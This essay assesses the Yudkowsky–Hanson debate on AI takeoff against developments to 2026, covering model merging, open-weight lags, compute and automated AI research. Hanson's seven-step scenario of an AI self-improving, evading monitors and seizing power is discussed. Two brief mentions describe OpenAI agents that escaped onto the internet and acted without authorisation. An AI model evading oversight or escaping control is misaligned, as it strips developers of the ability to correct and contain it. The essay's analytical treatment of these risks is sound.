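The sharpest disagreement is about weights. If two projects could combine what their networks had learned by averaging the weights, sharing that learning would be as easy as copying a file. 1a3orn noted that averaging works for some image generators that share an architecture and training data. It usually fails for networks with separate training histories.

Networks A and B each have two hidden units. Each unit multiplies the input by a weight, replaces any negative result with zero, and multiplies what is left by a second weight. The network's output is the sum of the two results. In A, both weights of unit 1 are 1 and both weights of unit 2 are −1. If the input is 3, unit 1 outputs 3 and unit 2 outputs zero. If the input is −3, unit 1 outputs zero, and unit 2 turns the input into 3 and then back into −3. So A always returns its input. B has the same two units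 in the opposite order, so it also returns its input. Averaging the corresponding weights of A and B makes every weight zero, so the merged network outputs zero for any input.

A layer of n units can be ordered in n! ways, so a network with k such layers has (n!)<sup>k</sup> versions that all compute the same thing. Two networks that started from different random weights will almost never end up in matching versions. Networks that began as copies of one trained model avoid this mismatch because each unit mostly keeps its original role. Song and Zheng call this shared starting point the most important condition for merging language models. They also show that, under standard assumptions, the worst-case damage from averaging two networks' weights grows with the square of the distance between them, so halving the distance cuts the worst-case damage to a quarter.

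In the 2023 discussion, one commenter noted that averaging can pass knowledge between language models if they share a starting point and early training. Another replied that this condition would rule out sharing among the vast majority of large language models. But Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa had already found a partial way around it in *Git Re-Basin* (2022). They reordered the units of one small image network to match those of another and could then average the two without any rise in error, though they also found a case in which reordering was not enough.

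Transformers are harder to align because one can also rotate or rescale their internal coordinates and cancel out the change elsewhere. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, learned such adjustments for both networks until the blends between them worked. Blending added almost no error for language models with 160 million weights and a little for those with billions.

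But a blend can work without containing more knowledge than its parents. Another commenter had proposed the harder test of training one transformer on text that contains fact X but not fact Y, training a second on text that contains Y but not X, and then trying to get both facts into one network. The nearest thing to a success used much smaller networks that classify images. In *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026), Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai trained one network on handwritten digits and another on pictures of clothing. They rearranged the units so that each network's weights would respond only weakly to the other's signals, then added the weights. The merged network gave roughly the same answers as running both networks and combining their outputs. The thesis *Model Merging* (2026) still calls the problem "largely unsolved" for large models with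 different training data.

Merging also requires both sets of weights, and the leading laboratories don't share theirs with competitors. Yudkowsky's prediction has therefore held up well so far for trained weights.

His remark about different languages has held up less well. As a language model reads, it stores intermediate results for each word in a key-value cache. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) found in *Cache-to-Cache* that the caches of two models looked nothing alike, but that a small network could learn to translate one into the other. They built adapters of this kind for Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. A model that received another's translated cache scored 3.1 to 5.4 percent higher than one that received a written message, and the pair worked about two and a half times as fast. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) describes a method that needs no trained adapter, but it requires the two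 caches to have the same dimensions and was tested only within one model family.

"Approximately impossible" was therefore too strong. Still, the receiving model gets only another model's reading of one text. Its own weights don't change, so it learns nothing lasting.

### Learning from outputs, and buying them

A rival can also train a weaker model on a strong model's answers to a large number of questions. This is called distillation, and it requires neither the strong model's weights nor a shared architecture. In 2023 one commenter described it as the main method among hobbyists, who were using GPT-4's answers to improve versions of Meta's LLaMA. More elaborate methods fuse models by matching the probabilities they assign to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). This is difficult because different models split text into different tokens, and *Probabilistic Token Alignment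 for Large Language Model Fusion* (2025) proposes a more flexible way to match them.

Distillation doesn't clearly support either side's prediction. Yudkowsky had written that cheap computing makes it easier to share data and let each AI do its own learning, which fairly describes distillation. But he was arguing that gains would stay inside one project, and they haven't if a rival ends up with much of the same ability, even if the rival's model had to learn everything again. He was more accurate about how AIs would acquire content than about what this meant for locality.

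Distillation is a limited form of spillover because it can only copy a released model and doesn't transfer the methods for building the next one. Closed laboratories may also be able to train continually on feedback from their own users, which rivals can't collect by querying the model. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) calls such training the first clear technical area in which closed laboratories could dominate open-weight models.

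Services are the simplest case. The leading companies sell the use of their models to almost anyone, much as Hanson expected. Even the commenter who sided with Yudkowsky on learned content gave Hanson an "obvious advantage" on massive capital investment and large projects that sell their output to the world. Sales spread the benefits of a model widely, and customers can use a rented model to speed up their own AI research, but the seller decides what to offer and can stop selling.

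### How far apart the projects are

The leading laboratories have models of similar capability. On 23 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1, which put Google closer to first place than at any time since February.

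AI projects sometimes reach the same discovery at almost the same time. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic, takes exponential time to solve, and many other results in computer science assumed it. OpenAI released a refutation produced by AI, with a machine-checked proof, on 26 October 2026, as Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic also posted a refutation. According to its paper, *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. That was ten days before OpenAI's release, so the model did not get the idea from that release.

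Two laboratories with similar methods and the same published mathematics can make the same discovery without copying each other, which is different from spillover. In the model of leads, the gap between them then stays small even if nothing leaks, because neither project grows much faster than the other. One coincidence is weak evidence, though, since a fair count would have to include the discoveries that only one laboratory made.

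The lag of open-weight models is a better indication of how soon a given level of ability becomes available to everyone. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) measures the lag from the first day a proprietary model on sale had scored as well to the day the open-weight model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. No better open-weight model had come out by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier flagship releases had trailed by similar amounts, from 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B to 130 for DeepSeek-R1.

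Most other measures give longer lags. The research group Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model is six to seven months behind, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on seventeen benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with secret questions. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen. If so, the public rankings understate how far behind open models are.

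It is also unclear whether the gap between open and closed models is growing or shrinking. It narrowed considerably between 2023 and the end of 2024. On a composite score from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Meta's Llama 2 got 39.9 against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, while DeepSeek V3 got 94.1 against 95.5 for GPT-4o in December 2024. Epoch AI's estimate of the gap has since risen from three months to four. However, Mozilla fitted trends to data on how long a task models can handle and found that the length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If those trends continued, open models would catch up.

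These figures show how large the leads are, but they don't measure spillover directly, because open-weight developers also do their own research. Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months and that closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. That lead is commercially useful but far from decisive.

### What could still keep gains local

All these lags are measured from public releases. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If Anthropic had a model as good as Fable 5.1 two months before it released one, Kimi was about four months behind at its release, not two. The same doubt applies to the gaps between the leading companies, because each company chooses when to release its models. Anthropic's work on 3-SAT, for example, came from an internal model that public rankings would not have covered.

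Computing power is harder to share than anything discussed so far, and AI has come to use much more of it. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reports that the computing power spent on training runs doubled every six months from 2012 to 2020, an increase by a factor of about 65,000. By contrast, Yudkowsky guessed in 2008 that a desktop computer of the day could probably run a mind about as smart as a human's, and in the 2011 debate he and Hanson often returned to the idea of a "brain in a box in a basement".

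This makes the basement project very unlikely. A small team could still have a brilliant idea, but it would need to rent or steal an enormous number of chips to compete with companies that already have them, and somebody would probably notice. (A secret project would not appear in public rankings, so the rankings alone can't rule it out.)

The same need for chips also limits the number of leading competitors. The newsletter Interconnects counts only four substantive providers of closed models, compared with many providers of open ones. A rival that steals the leader's weights gets the whole model at once, but with a tenth of the leader's chips, it can run only a tenth as many copies. Once AIs do most of the research, the rival would therefore have about a tenth of the leader's research staff. So even if software spread perfectly between projects, the two would not be equal.

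Yudkowsky's 2013 conditions for an extremely local takeoff now hold only partly. There are few leading projects, and they keep their data recipes, their users' feedback and their best models to themselves. But their designs are similar enough that a good idea from one would usually work in another. The forecast that a lone project would surprise the world has fared badly, but one of a few giant developers might still pull away from the others.

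Today's small gaps don't settle that question, because they come from a period of comparatively slow growth. A lag of 4.4 months puts a project behind by a factor of 1.74 when ability doubles every 5.5 months, but would put it behind by a factor of 21 if ability doubled every month. The leader could also lengthen the lag by keeping its best model off the market, so that rivals couldn't distil or rent it.

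## How each side reads language models

Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about what a mind is made of and how people would build one. Language models bear on almost all of these disputes. They are the most general AI systems yet, they need enormous amounts of hardware, and they learn from text that people wrote. Supporters of each man can therefore cite them as evidence that he was right.

In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, 1a3orn asked whether someone who believed Yudkowsky or someone who believed Hanson would have been more surprised by the fifteen years after the debate. This is a sensible test because the debate included few dates and even fewer probabilities, but people can still disagree about what the two men predicted. One reader argued that a prediction still in dispute after its time has come may have been too vague to test, like astrology.

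### Hardware and algorithms

Yudkowsky thought AI needed better algorithms far more than bigger computers. He imagined a human-level mind running on a desktop from 2008, and guessed that it might even fit on one from 1996. He thought a mind designed by a superintelligence would need only a substantially smaller computer. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but he said we can learn very little from this because most of the difference is almost certainly algorithmic. He could not rule out that a large agency would build the first advanced AI on huge amounts of hardware, though he found that case hard to analyse.

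Hanson wrote less about hardware but considered it more important. He thought AI succeeds when computers become cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously". He expected future superintelligences to owe their abilities mainly to vast amounts of content and computing resources.

1a3orn agrees with Hanson here, and it is hard to disagree. The current era of AI began in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition network. Its creators wrote their code for graphics chips, which let them train a far larger network in a week than was possible before. Most later progress also depended on more computing power. 1a3orn estimates that even a start-up that spends little by today's standards has to buy a machine that would have been the world's most powerful supercomputer in 2008.

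In a 2021 exchange with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky attributed the reliance on huge computers to "cognitive limitations of the researchers rather than a basic fact about computer science". That may be true, but nobody can check it without finding better algorithms.

His estimate looks less strange if we separate running a mind from creating one. A language model with 4 billion weights, stored at four bits each, fits in 2 gigabytes of memory and needs about 8 billion arithmetic operations to produce a token. A good desktop in 2008 could do very roughly 50 billion operations a second, enough to run the model at a tolerable speed. Such a model is well below the best available today but far more capable than anything that ran on desktops in 2008. Training takes about three times as many operations per token, so training on 10 trillion tokens, an ordinary amount today, would have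 taken the same desktop about 150,000 years.

Yudkowsky may still be right about how little hardware a finished mind needs. But a basement project would have to create the mind first, and every known way to do that takes a lot of computing power. Some commenters on 1a3orn's review defended Yudkowsky by noting that new models often match older ones ten times their size. Another replied that even on the estimates most favorable to him, computing power accounts for about half of the progress.

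### Human knowledge and AlphaGo Zero

Hanson thought that accumulated content mattered more than the architecture of any one mind. He said that if someone gave a group of humans better brains and left them in a forest, the rest of us would still outcompete them because we have so much more to draw on. Yudkowsky answered that humans' architecture had let them outcompete species with a head start of millions of years.

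In 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that reached superhuman strength at Go in three days by playing against itself, without studying any human games. Yudkowsky wrote that it had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better as a result. He thought this supported his earlier argument that "Human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap". AlphaGo Zero was also simpler than Hanson's picture of AI would suggest. A single laboratory had built it, without a market of firms supplying components. Over about two years, computer Go had gone from never seriously threatening a professional to being far beyond all of them, without any self-improvement. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not foreseen this and would have lost money betting against it.

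Hanson replied that this was very weak evidence, because his view had always allowed for narrow tools to improve quickly without much content. The reply fits his earlier statements, but it means that no game-playing program could have counted heavily against his view. Christiano has also questioned the evidence, because few firms had competed to build Go programs, which left one laboratory more room to make a large jump than it would have in a crowded industry.

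Yudkowsky had expected this kind of answer. He wrote that Hanson might now say that the real world, unlike a board game, contains facts that take centuries to collect and that an AI could not absorb quickly. In that case, Yudkowsky argued, Hanson should write the assumption down, because the world would end if it was false.

Language models offered a better test because they are not narrow, and they seemed at first to favour Hanson. Their makers train them on a large fraction of everything people have written. According to 1a3orn, much of the craft lies in choosing the mixture of training data, such as whether 5 or 15 percent of it should be computer code. 1a3orn also argued that AI still needed human data in more complicated games, citing DeepMind's StarCraft II player and OpenAI's Dota 2 player. The StarCraft II example is sound, but the Dota 2 player learned from self-play without human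 games. Its designers did, however, create its rewards by hand and script some of its choices. 1a3orn was willing to award Hanson a fraction of a point but thought the predictions were too vague for either man to claim victory.

One commenter conceded this point to Hanson more firmly, because the leading systems of 2023 relied on imitating human experts and mostly did not produce new knowledge. That description was fair at the time but is now outdated, since AI systems have found results that human experts had not, including the 2026 refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

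Meanwhile, developers had added a second stage of training that has more in common with AlphaGo Zero. After learning from human text, a model attempts many problems whose answers a computer can check, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This reinforcement learning produced the "reasoning models" of 2024 and 2025. For a while it seemed to work only where answers were easy to check. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* recounts that the new models were much better at mathematics, logic and code but still could not book a flight or organise an event. As a result, a senior employee of an AI company came to expect a longer wait for general AI.

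The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel drew a similar conclusion in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Laboratories were training models in particular skills, such as making a consultant's PowerPoint slides, and Patel argued that they would hardly bother if they expected the models to learn such skills on the job. This is close to Hanson's idea that general ability consists of many separate abilities, each of which somebody has to supply.

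The doubts soon faded. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025 but two months later called them "alien tools" that were disrupting his profession. According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), by November 2026 Patel himself expected superintelligence by 2030.

AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human knowledge, but no general system has yet learned everything that way, so Hanson was right that content matters. But he expected the need for content to slow AI down and to make each project depend on many others. Instead, developers collected much of humanity's written knowledge from the internet, and a model absorbs it in a single training run lasting months. Yudkowsky asked in 2017 whether an AI could absorb human knowledge quickly, and language models have shown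 that it can for written knowledge.

### Few insights or many

Yudkowsky expected a handful of deep insights to carry AI from below human level to above it. He once put the number at about ten, and elsewhere said that only one or two might be important. Hanson thought powerful architectural insights were rare and expected progress to come mostly from thousands of small insights, as in his Engelbart example.

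1a3orn sides with Hanson on this, partly because Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred little ways. An admirer of Yudkowsky could answer with a short list: the transformer, training to predict the next word, reinforcement learning on checkable problems, and perhaps a few more.

Both descriptions can fit the same history. Hanson himself suggested that the sizes of insights roughly follow a power law. Suppose a technology rests on 1,000 insights, and the second largest contributes half as much as the largest, the third a third as much, and so on. The ten largest account for 39 percent of the total and the other 990 for 61 percent. A historian of the field would focus on the ten, while an engineer who had to make the technology work would remember the 990.

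Local foom depends on whether one small team could have the decisive insights and get most of the benefit before anyone else. So far this has not happened. Google published the transformer, and OpenAI used it to build the GPT models. Even an insight this large took years of investment and engineering to produce large benefits, and by then other developers had read about it.

### One system for many tasks

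The evidence on generality favours Yudkowsky. Hanson expected thousands of separate modules, while Yudkowsky thought the important abilities came together. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could build an AI that did biology research about as well as a human but could learn no other job. He compared such an AI to a global economy that could make toasters but not dishwashers.

In 2021 Yudkowsky told Ngo that, on a line between Hanson's view and his own, the truth lay "far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer". He recalled telling Hanson that people design cars without having a "Car Design Cortex", which suggested that one architecture could serve many purposes. He said that GPT-3 turned out simpler in design and more general than even he had argued it would be, and that Hanson had not thought something like GPT-3 should exist.

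1a3orn searched the text of the debate for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and could not find the argument. In some passages, like the one about biology research, Yudkowsky predicts that human-level AI will be broad, but a broad system could still have a very complicated design. Yudkowsky may have made the argument somewhere else, or may be remembering what he meant rather than what he wrote.

This affects how much credit he deserves for foresight more than it affects Hanson's problem. If every ability needed its own carefully built module, one would not expect a single network to be able to draft a contract, debug a program and explain a chemical reaction. One could reply on Hanson's behalf that a trained network contains thousands of modules it learned by itself. But then one project can produce them all in one training run, and his argument that no single project could invent so many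 is much weaker.

This is also awkward for Yudkowsky. Simple systems may have become general earlier than he expected, but they did so well before any of them was capable of runaway self-improvement. The world has had years to use, study and regulate broadly capable AI, which a reader of the 2008 posts would not have expected.

### Cyc and brain emulations

Two of the predictions are easier to score. Hanson thought in 2008 that serious AI projects would want to import the facts in Cyc, a hand-built database. Yudkowsky proposed replacing all the English names in such a system with meaningless symbols to see what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play exactly as well as before, but he thought the test would show that Cyc contained almost no knowledge of the world. Cyc's makers now report 25 million axioms and still have customers, but Yudkowsky was right, since today's leading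 AI systems don't need it.

Hanson also thought ems were slightly more likely to arrive before hand-coded AI than after it. 1a3orn credits Yudkowsky on this point too, but gives it little weight because both men stressed how unsure they were about dates. Hanson's 2008 estimate of two to six decades has not run out, since even the low end is 2028. But AI has advanced so much since he made it, and ems so little, that the order he expected now looks very unlikely.

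Overall, 1a3orn thought Hanson's record was a little better, and that one would have to give Cyc a lot of weight to call it a draw. A commenter thought Yudkowsky was right about short timelines and very general architectures, that Hanson was right about computing power, massive investment and large commercial projects, and that each was clearly wrong where the other was right.

In short, Yudkowsky seems to have been better on what AI could become and how soon, which bears mostly on claims 1 and 2, while Hanson was better on what sort of organisation could build it, which bears on claim 3. This is uncomfortable for anyone who wants to adopt either man's view whole.

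### What Yudkowsky and MIRI say now

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The critic Clara Collier complained in Asterisk's *More Was Possible* that roughly its first two thirds repeat the story Yudkowsky told between 2005 and 2008. AI now has a different architecture, different training methods and different requirements for progress, she wrote, yet the core of the story is the same. (She noted that Yudkowsky had long been sceptical of neural networks and had admitted that this was a mistake.)

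Duncan Sabien, who worked for MIRI at the time, answered a similar complaint online, stressing that he could not speak for Yudkowsky with authority. As he understood it, Yudkowsky's position never depended on the choice between deep learning and other methods. Yudkowsky had guessed at which methods would work and had sometimes guessed wrong. On this view, predicting the course of AI is like predicting a game against the chess program Stockfish, where it is easy to predict that Stockfish will win even though its moves are hard to predict.

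Another participant corrected one charge against Yudkowsky, that until about 2015 he believed in AI built from hand-written logical rules. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that such systems would never become generally intelligent, even on "a computer the size of the moon".

Sabien's defence works for only some of the six claims. Whether AI will far exceed human ability, and whether it will have the wrong goals, may well not depend on who builds it or how. But claim 3 is about what happens before the final outcome. Yudkowsky expected one project to get far ahead partly because he thought a few insights and a modest computer would be enough. If those guesses were wrong, he needs other reasons to expect a local takeoff, even if the final outcome he fears is the same.

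Yudkowsky and his colleagues have said fairly clearly that they still expect a runaway, but only above a level of ability that AI has not reached. In a 2021 exchange with the investor Jaan Tallinn, Yudkowsky distinguished a slide, an edge and a fall. On the slide, AI improves because people add computing power and data. He had no firm view of how fast this would go. The edge is the level of ability beyond which an AI can improve itself all the way to superintelligence, which is the fall. He was confident that the edge is at most a little above the level of a John von Neumann who could read his own source code and experiment on copies of himself, and he thought it might be lower, even below the human level.

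Soares wrote in 2022 that the important lesson of recursive self-improvement was that a sufficiently smart AI would rapidly leave humans behind, by whatever route, and never that someone would build a small "seed" AI that rewrites itself. He acknowledged that he or Yudkowsky might have confused the threshold for self-improvement with other thresholds, such as whichever one our ancestors crossed and chimpanzees did not. He guessed that self-modification would play some part, but he no longer gave it a special role.

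Christiano asked why there should be a sharp threshold. Yudkowsky had once suggested that an AI could be far better than people at programming because humans lack a "codic cortex", a part of the brain specialised for code. Christiano pointed out that the systems that write code learn to do it in much the same style and with the same tools as human programmers. They seemed likely to reach human level at programming around the same time as at other things.

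The argument in *The Problem*, MIRI's introduction to the subject, hardly depends on self-improvement. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that AI progress has no reason to stop at the human level, because computers that learn to do a task at all usually go on to do it far better than people. They still use AlphaGo Zero as an example. They would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it took two decades.

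*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reviews the year since the book was published. It describes the rise of coding agents, an Anthropic model with the hacking ability of a nation state, and the agents that got loose inside OpenAI and reached the internet. These events support the view that AI is becoming powerful and hard to control, but none of them is a foom.

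### What Hanson says now

Hanson has changed his position less than almost anyone else in the field. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several centuries. Bergal (2019), one of his interviewers, thought this explained much of his disagreement with people who worry about AI risk, since AI researchers estimated about fifty years. If the danger is that remote, it makes sense to save the money and wait until there are concrete designs to study.

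In 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI risk a public issue, Hanson restated his case. He said the new chatbots were "especially unlike" the systems people fear, which he described as self-improving, very broadly capable agents with hidden intentions. He found it odd that people had chosen this moment to worry. Based on past economic revolutions, he expected the next one to take about a decade, giving developers plenty of time to notice problems through ordinary testing. He also said that in the past, large parts of the world had grown together, rather than "one tiny part suddenly exterminating all the rest".

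His remark about chatbots was reasonable in 2023 but no longer holds up well. Companies now sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks, and the OpenAI agents that escaped in 2026 did things nobody had authorised, even though they concealed little of what they were from anyone who read their messages. His historical argument also has problems. One reader objected that three past revolutions are too few to support a forecast. Another pointed out that each began with a small group, numbering a few thousand people in East Africa, perhaps a million at most in Mesopotamia, and a few million in Britain. Their descendants or imitators then displaced nearly everyone who lived in the old way, so whether the world "grew together" depends on whether one counts the people who were displaced.

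In 2024 Hanson debated the podcaster Liron Shapira. Hanson said his preferred measure was the share of jobs that AI can do more cheaply than people, and that it was "not at all crazy" to think humans would still do some jobs better in 2100. Shapira looked instead at how many kinds of goals AI can achieve and how well, and by that measure he saw progress speeding up everywhere.

The old dispute about culture and brains lay behind this. Hanson said that growth comes from innovation, which consists of invention and diffusion, and that diffusion usually matters more. Shapira replied in his written analysis that diffusion inside one giant AI would take less than a millisecond. This is a good reply if such an AI exists, because the single project would have an advantage in what Hanson considers most important. But it doesn't explain how the AI would get so far ahead in the first place.

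Hanson put the chance of doom below 1 percent, because he thought the usual scenario needed seven things to be true:

- A weak system improves itself by many orders of magnitude.
- Nobody monitors it well enough to stop it.
- Its abilities become very broad.
- It has goals and plans, and acts on them.
- It does not obey its makers.
- Its values have moved away from theirs.
- No other AI notices and resists its attempt to take power.

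If each of the seven steps has an even chance and they are independent, the chance of all seven is 1 in 128 (about 0.8 percent). Shapira objected that they are not independent, because a system that has improved a millionfold and has its own goals is more likely to evade its monitors. If each step has an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all seven rises to 21 percent, and at 90 percent it is 48 percent, so the multiplication settles very little. Most of the disagreement is about the first step, and the last would matter much less in a scenario where many AIs took power together.

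Shapira also asked whether Hanson's method would detect a foom in time. He said that tigers watching the Industrial Revolution begin could not have evolved fast enough to respond. Hanson answered that humans, unlike tigers, can track growth rates and coordinate a response. He expected any acceleration to take about five years, not a weekend. As a warning sign, he would watch for AI automating jobs at a faster rate while revenue rises at the companies that supply the automation.

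Hanson's post *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow* gives the economic reasoning. "GPT" here stands for general purpose technology, such as steam, electricity or the personal computer. These technologies take decades to change the economy because firms have to reorganise their work and build other things to use with the technology. Hanson counts four cycles since 1900 in which the stock market and enthusiasm for automation rose and fell together. Three of the booms ended around 1929, 1973 and 2000, and he expects the fourth to end soon.

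### What the two readings rule out

Hanson's two warning signs now point in different directions. Employment has barely changed. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that he saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market (reported in Lichtenberg, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, 2026). A month later the economist Erik Brynjolfsson saw "no sign of economy-wide job destruction", though he thought entry-level work would probably suffer (reported in Slashdot, *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely*, 2026).

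*The tables have turned on AI sceptics* reports that OpenAI's revenue grew by 200 to 300 percent in 2025 and Anthropic's by around 800 percent. Companies that already earn billions almost never grow that fast. Hanson should, by his own rule, treat this growth as a departure from trend and look at it more closely.

The calm in the labour market is weaker evidence for Hanson than it looks, because Yudkowsky expected it too. In 2021 he told Ngo that he did not expect AI to affect GDP much until it was powerful enough to bypass the human economy entirely. Until then, he thought, businesses would use AI for one or two things and leave people to do the rest. If both men expect stable employment figures before a takeoff, we cannot use those figures to decide which of them is right. The figures would help only if they changed, since a long, steady rise in automation would fit Hanson's picture of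 growth better than Yudkowsky's.

AI can also do more than employers currently use it for. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimates that ten people with AI could now do most of the work of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, which had about thirty-five people when he ran it. This is one economist's judgement about one unusual office, and many of his former colleagues disliked it. But if he is roughly right, a forecast based on how many jobs AI has already taken will underestimate how many it could take.

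Hanson's forecast of a century or more is therefore seriously in doubt as a statement about what AI will be able to do. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted in Tabarrok's *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), no longer expects that anyone will ever need him to prove a theorem. Aaronson also thinks that if he had seen the news of September 2026 twenty years earlier, it would have looked to him like the start of a singularity. Even people who argue for patience now expect a much shorter wait than Hanson does. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks transformative AI is likely a decade away, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, recorded in July 2026. As a statement about jobs, Hanson's forecast has not yet been refuted, but it would be if AI took over most work in the next few decades.

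Events have also counted against some of Yudkowsky's forecasts. In 2021 he described GPT-3's output as "Not Science Yet", and doubted that just making the same design much larger could produce human-level performance. Developers also added reinforcement learning, but the systems that now settle open problems in mathematics descend directly from GPT-3. He had long believed that AI would pass quickly from the level of a dull person to that of Einstein, though by 2021 he allowed that the distance was a little greater than he used to think. GPT-4 could hold an intelligent conversation in 2023, and AI began making major discoveries in mathematics in 2026. Three years is quick for most technologies, but much longer than weeks or hours.

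Recent evidence bears most directly on Yudkowsky's claim about the edge. In mathematics, at least, the best systems of 2026 do work that would have earned a human mathematician a strong reputation, and they can read and write code, including the code used to train them. If AI became clearly better than von Neumann at research in general, then kept improving at an ordinary pace for several years, Yudkowsky's view would be wrong, and he has said enough to be held to that. Hanson's view would be wrong if a single developer's system pulled far ahead of all the others within a few months.

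## Whether automated AI research makes takeoff local again

Language models became powerful without improving themselves. People did the research, and much of what they found reached other laboratories within months. Developers are now handing that research over to the models. A company that does this with its best model, before anyone outside can use it, might pull ahead of its rivals. That would revive claim 3, though the takeoff would happen in a data centre rather than a basement.

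### The loop inside a company

The process works like this:

1. A company finishes training a model and keeps it in-house for a while.
2. It runs many copies of the model as researchers. They propose changes to the training method, write the code, run experiments and read the results.
3. Some of the changes work, so the same chips can train a better model or run more copies of the current one.
4. The company trains its next model with these changes.
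5. The new model is a better researcher than the old one and takes over its job.

In September 2026, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published a paper on this loop, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* Only thousands of people now do research on the most advanced AI. Since a company can run many copies of an AI system at once, automation could add the equivalent of millions more. The paper's many authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, so people inside both companies take the possibility seriously.

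The loop gets around two of Hanson's objections. He argued that a project keeping its discoveries to itself would forgo the revenue it needed to grow. But an AI company can sell its older models to pay for chips while using the newest one in-house. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, put OpenAI's revenue growth at three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's at about tenfold. Hanson also argued that better tools help outsiders almost as much as insiders. That is true only if outsiders have the same tools, and here they have older ones and far fewer chips. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, guessed that AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as outside users do.

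AI companies have already automated some of their research. According to GovAI, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI was doing 26 percent of its research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely finished research tasks that would take its staff days.

### What slows it down

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use chips. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, models the speed of software progress as proportional to

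(research labour)<sup>0.55</sup> × (computing power for experiments)<sup>0.45</sup>

In this model, with a fixed stock of chips, ten times as much labour makes progress about 3.5 times as fast, and a thousand times as much makes it 45 times as fast. A shortage of chips therefore slows the loop but never stops it. If every idea instead needs a fixed amount of testing, extra researchers no longer speed up progress once the chips are fully used. So the dispute over computing power is largely about how far better thinking can replace experiments.

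Training also takes time, often months for each new generation. Forethought accepts that both limits would slow progress, but sees plausible ways around them. Better algorithms have repeatedly made experiments and training runs more efficient. If that continues, the same chips can run more experiments, and each training run can finish sooner.

Research also gets harder as the easy ideas run out. The number r accounts for this, and the loop speeds up only if r is above 1. In a 2025 model for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2, a range wide enough to allow almost any outcome. At 0.4, each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the one before, and the loop soon stalls. At 1.2, each doubling takes 11 percent less time, and at 3.6 it takes 39 percent less.

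In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) calculates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. If his measure works like r, that means a value between 0.1 and 0.2, well below Forethought's range. He argues that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may be needed merely to stop progress from slowing. He also thinks that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest. He still expects AI to improve faster than almost any other technology, and he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it and that his own estimate needs better data.

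Some research tasks may resist automation, and these can hold up everything else. If the 26 percent of work that AI does at Anthropic took no time at all, and nothing else changed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. To make research ten times as fast, AI has to remove nine tenths of the time it takes. (AI also helps with much of the work that people supervise more closely, so 1.35 is not an estimate of its total effect.)

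*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested two models on one of the hardest tasks, inventing a new training method from start to finish. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and they had to beat a strong existing method. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent human invention that the models had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

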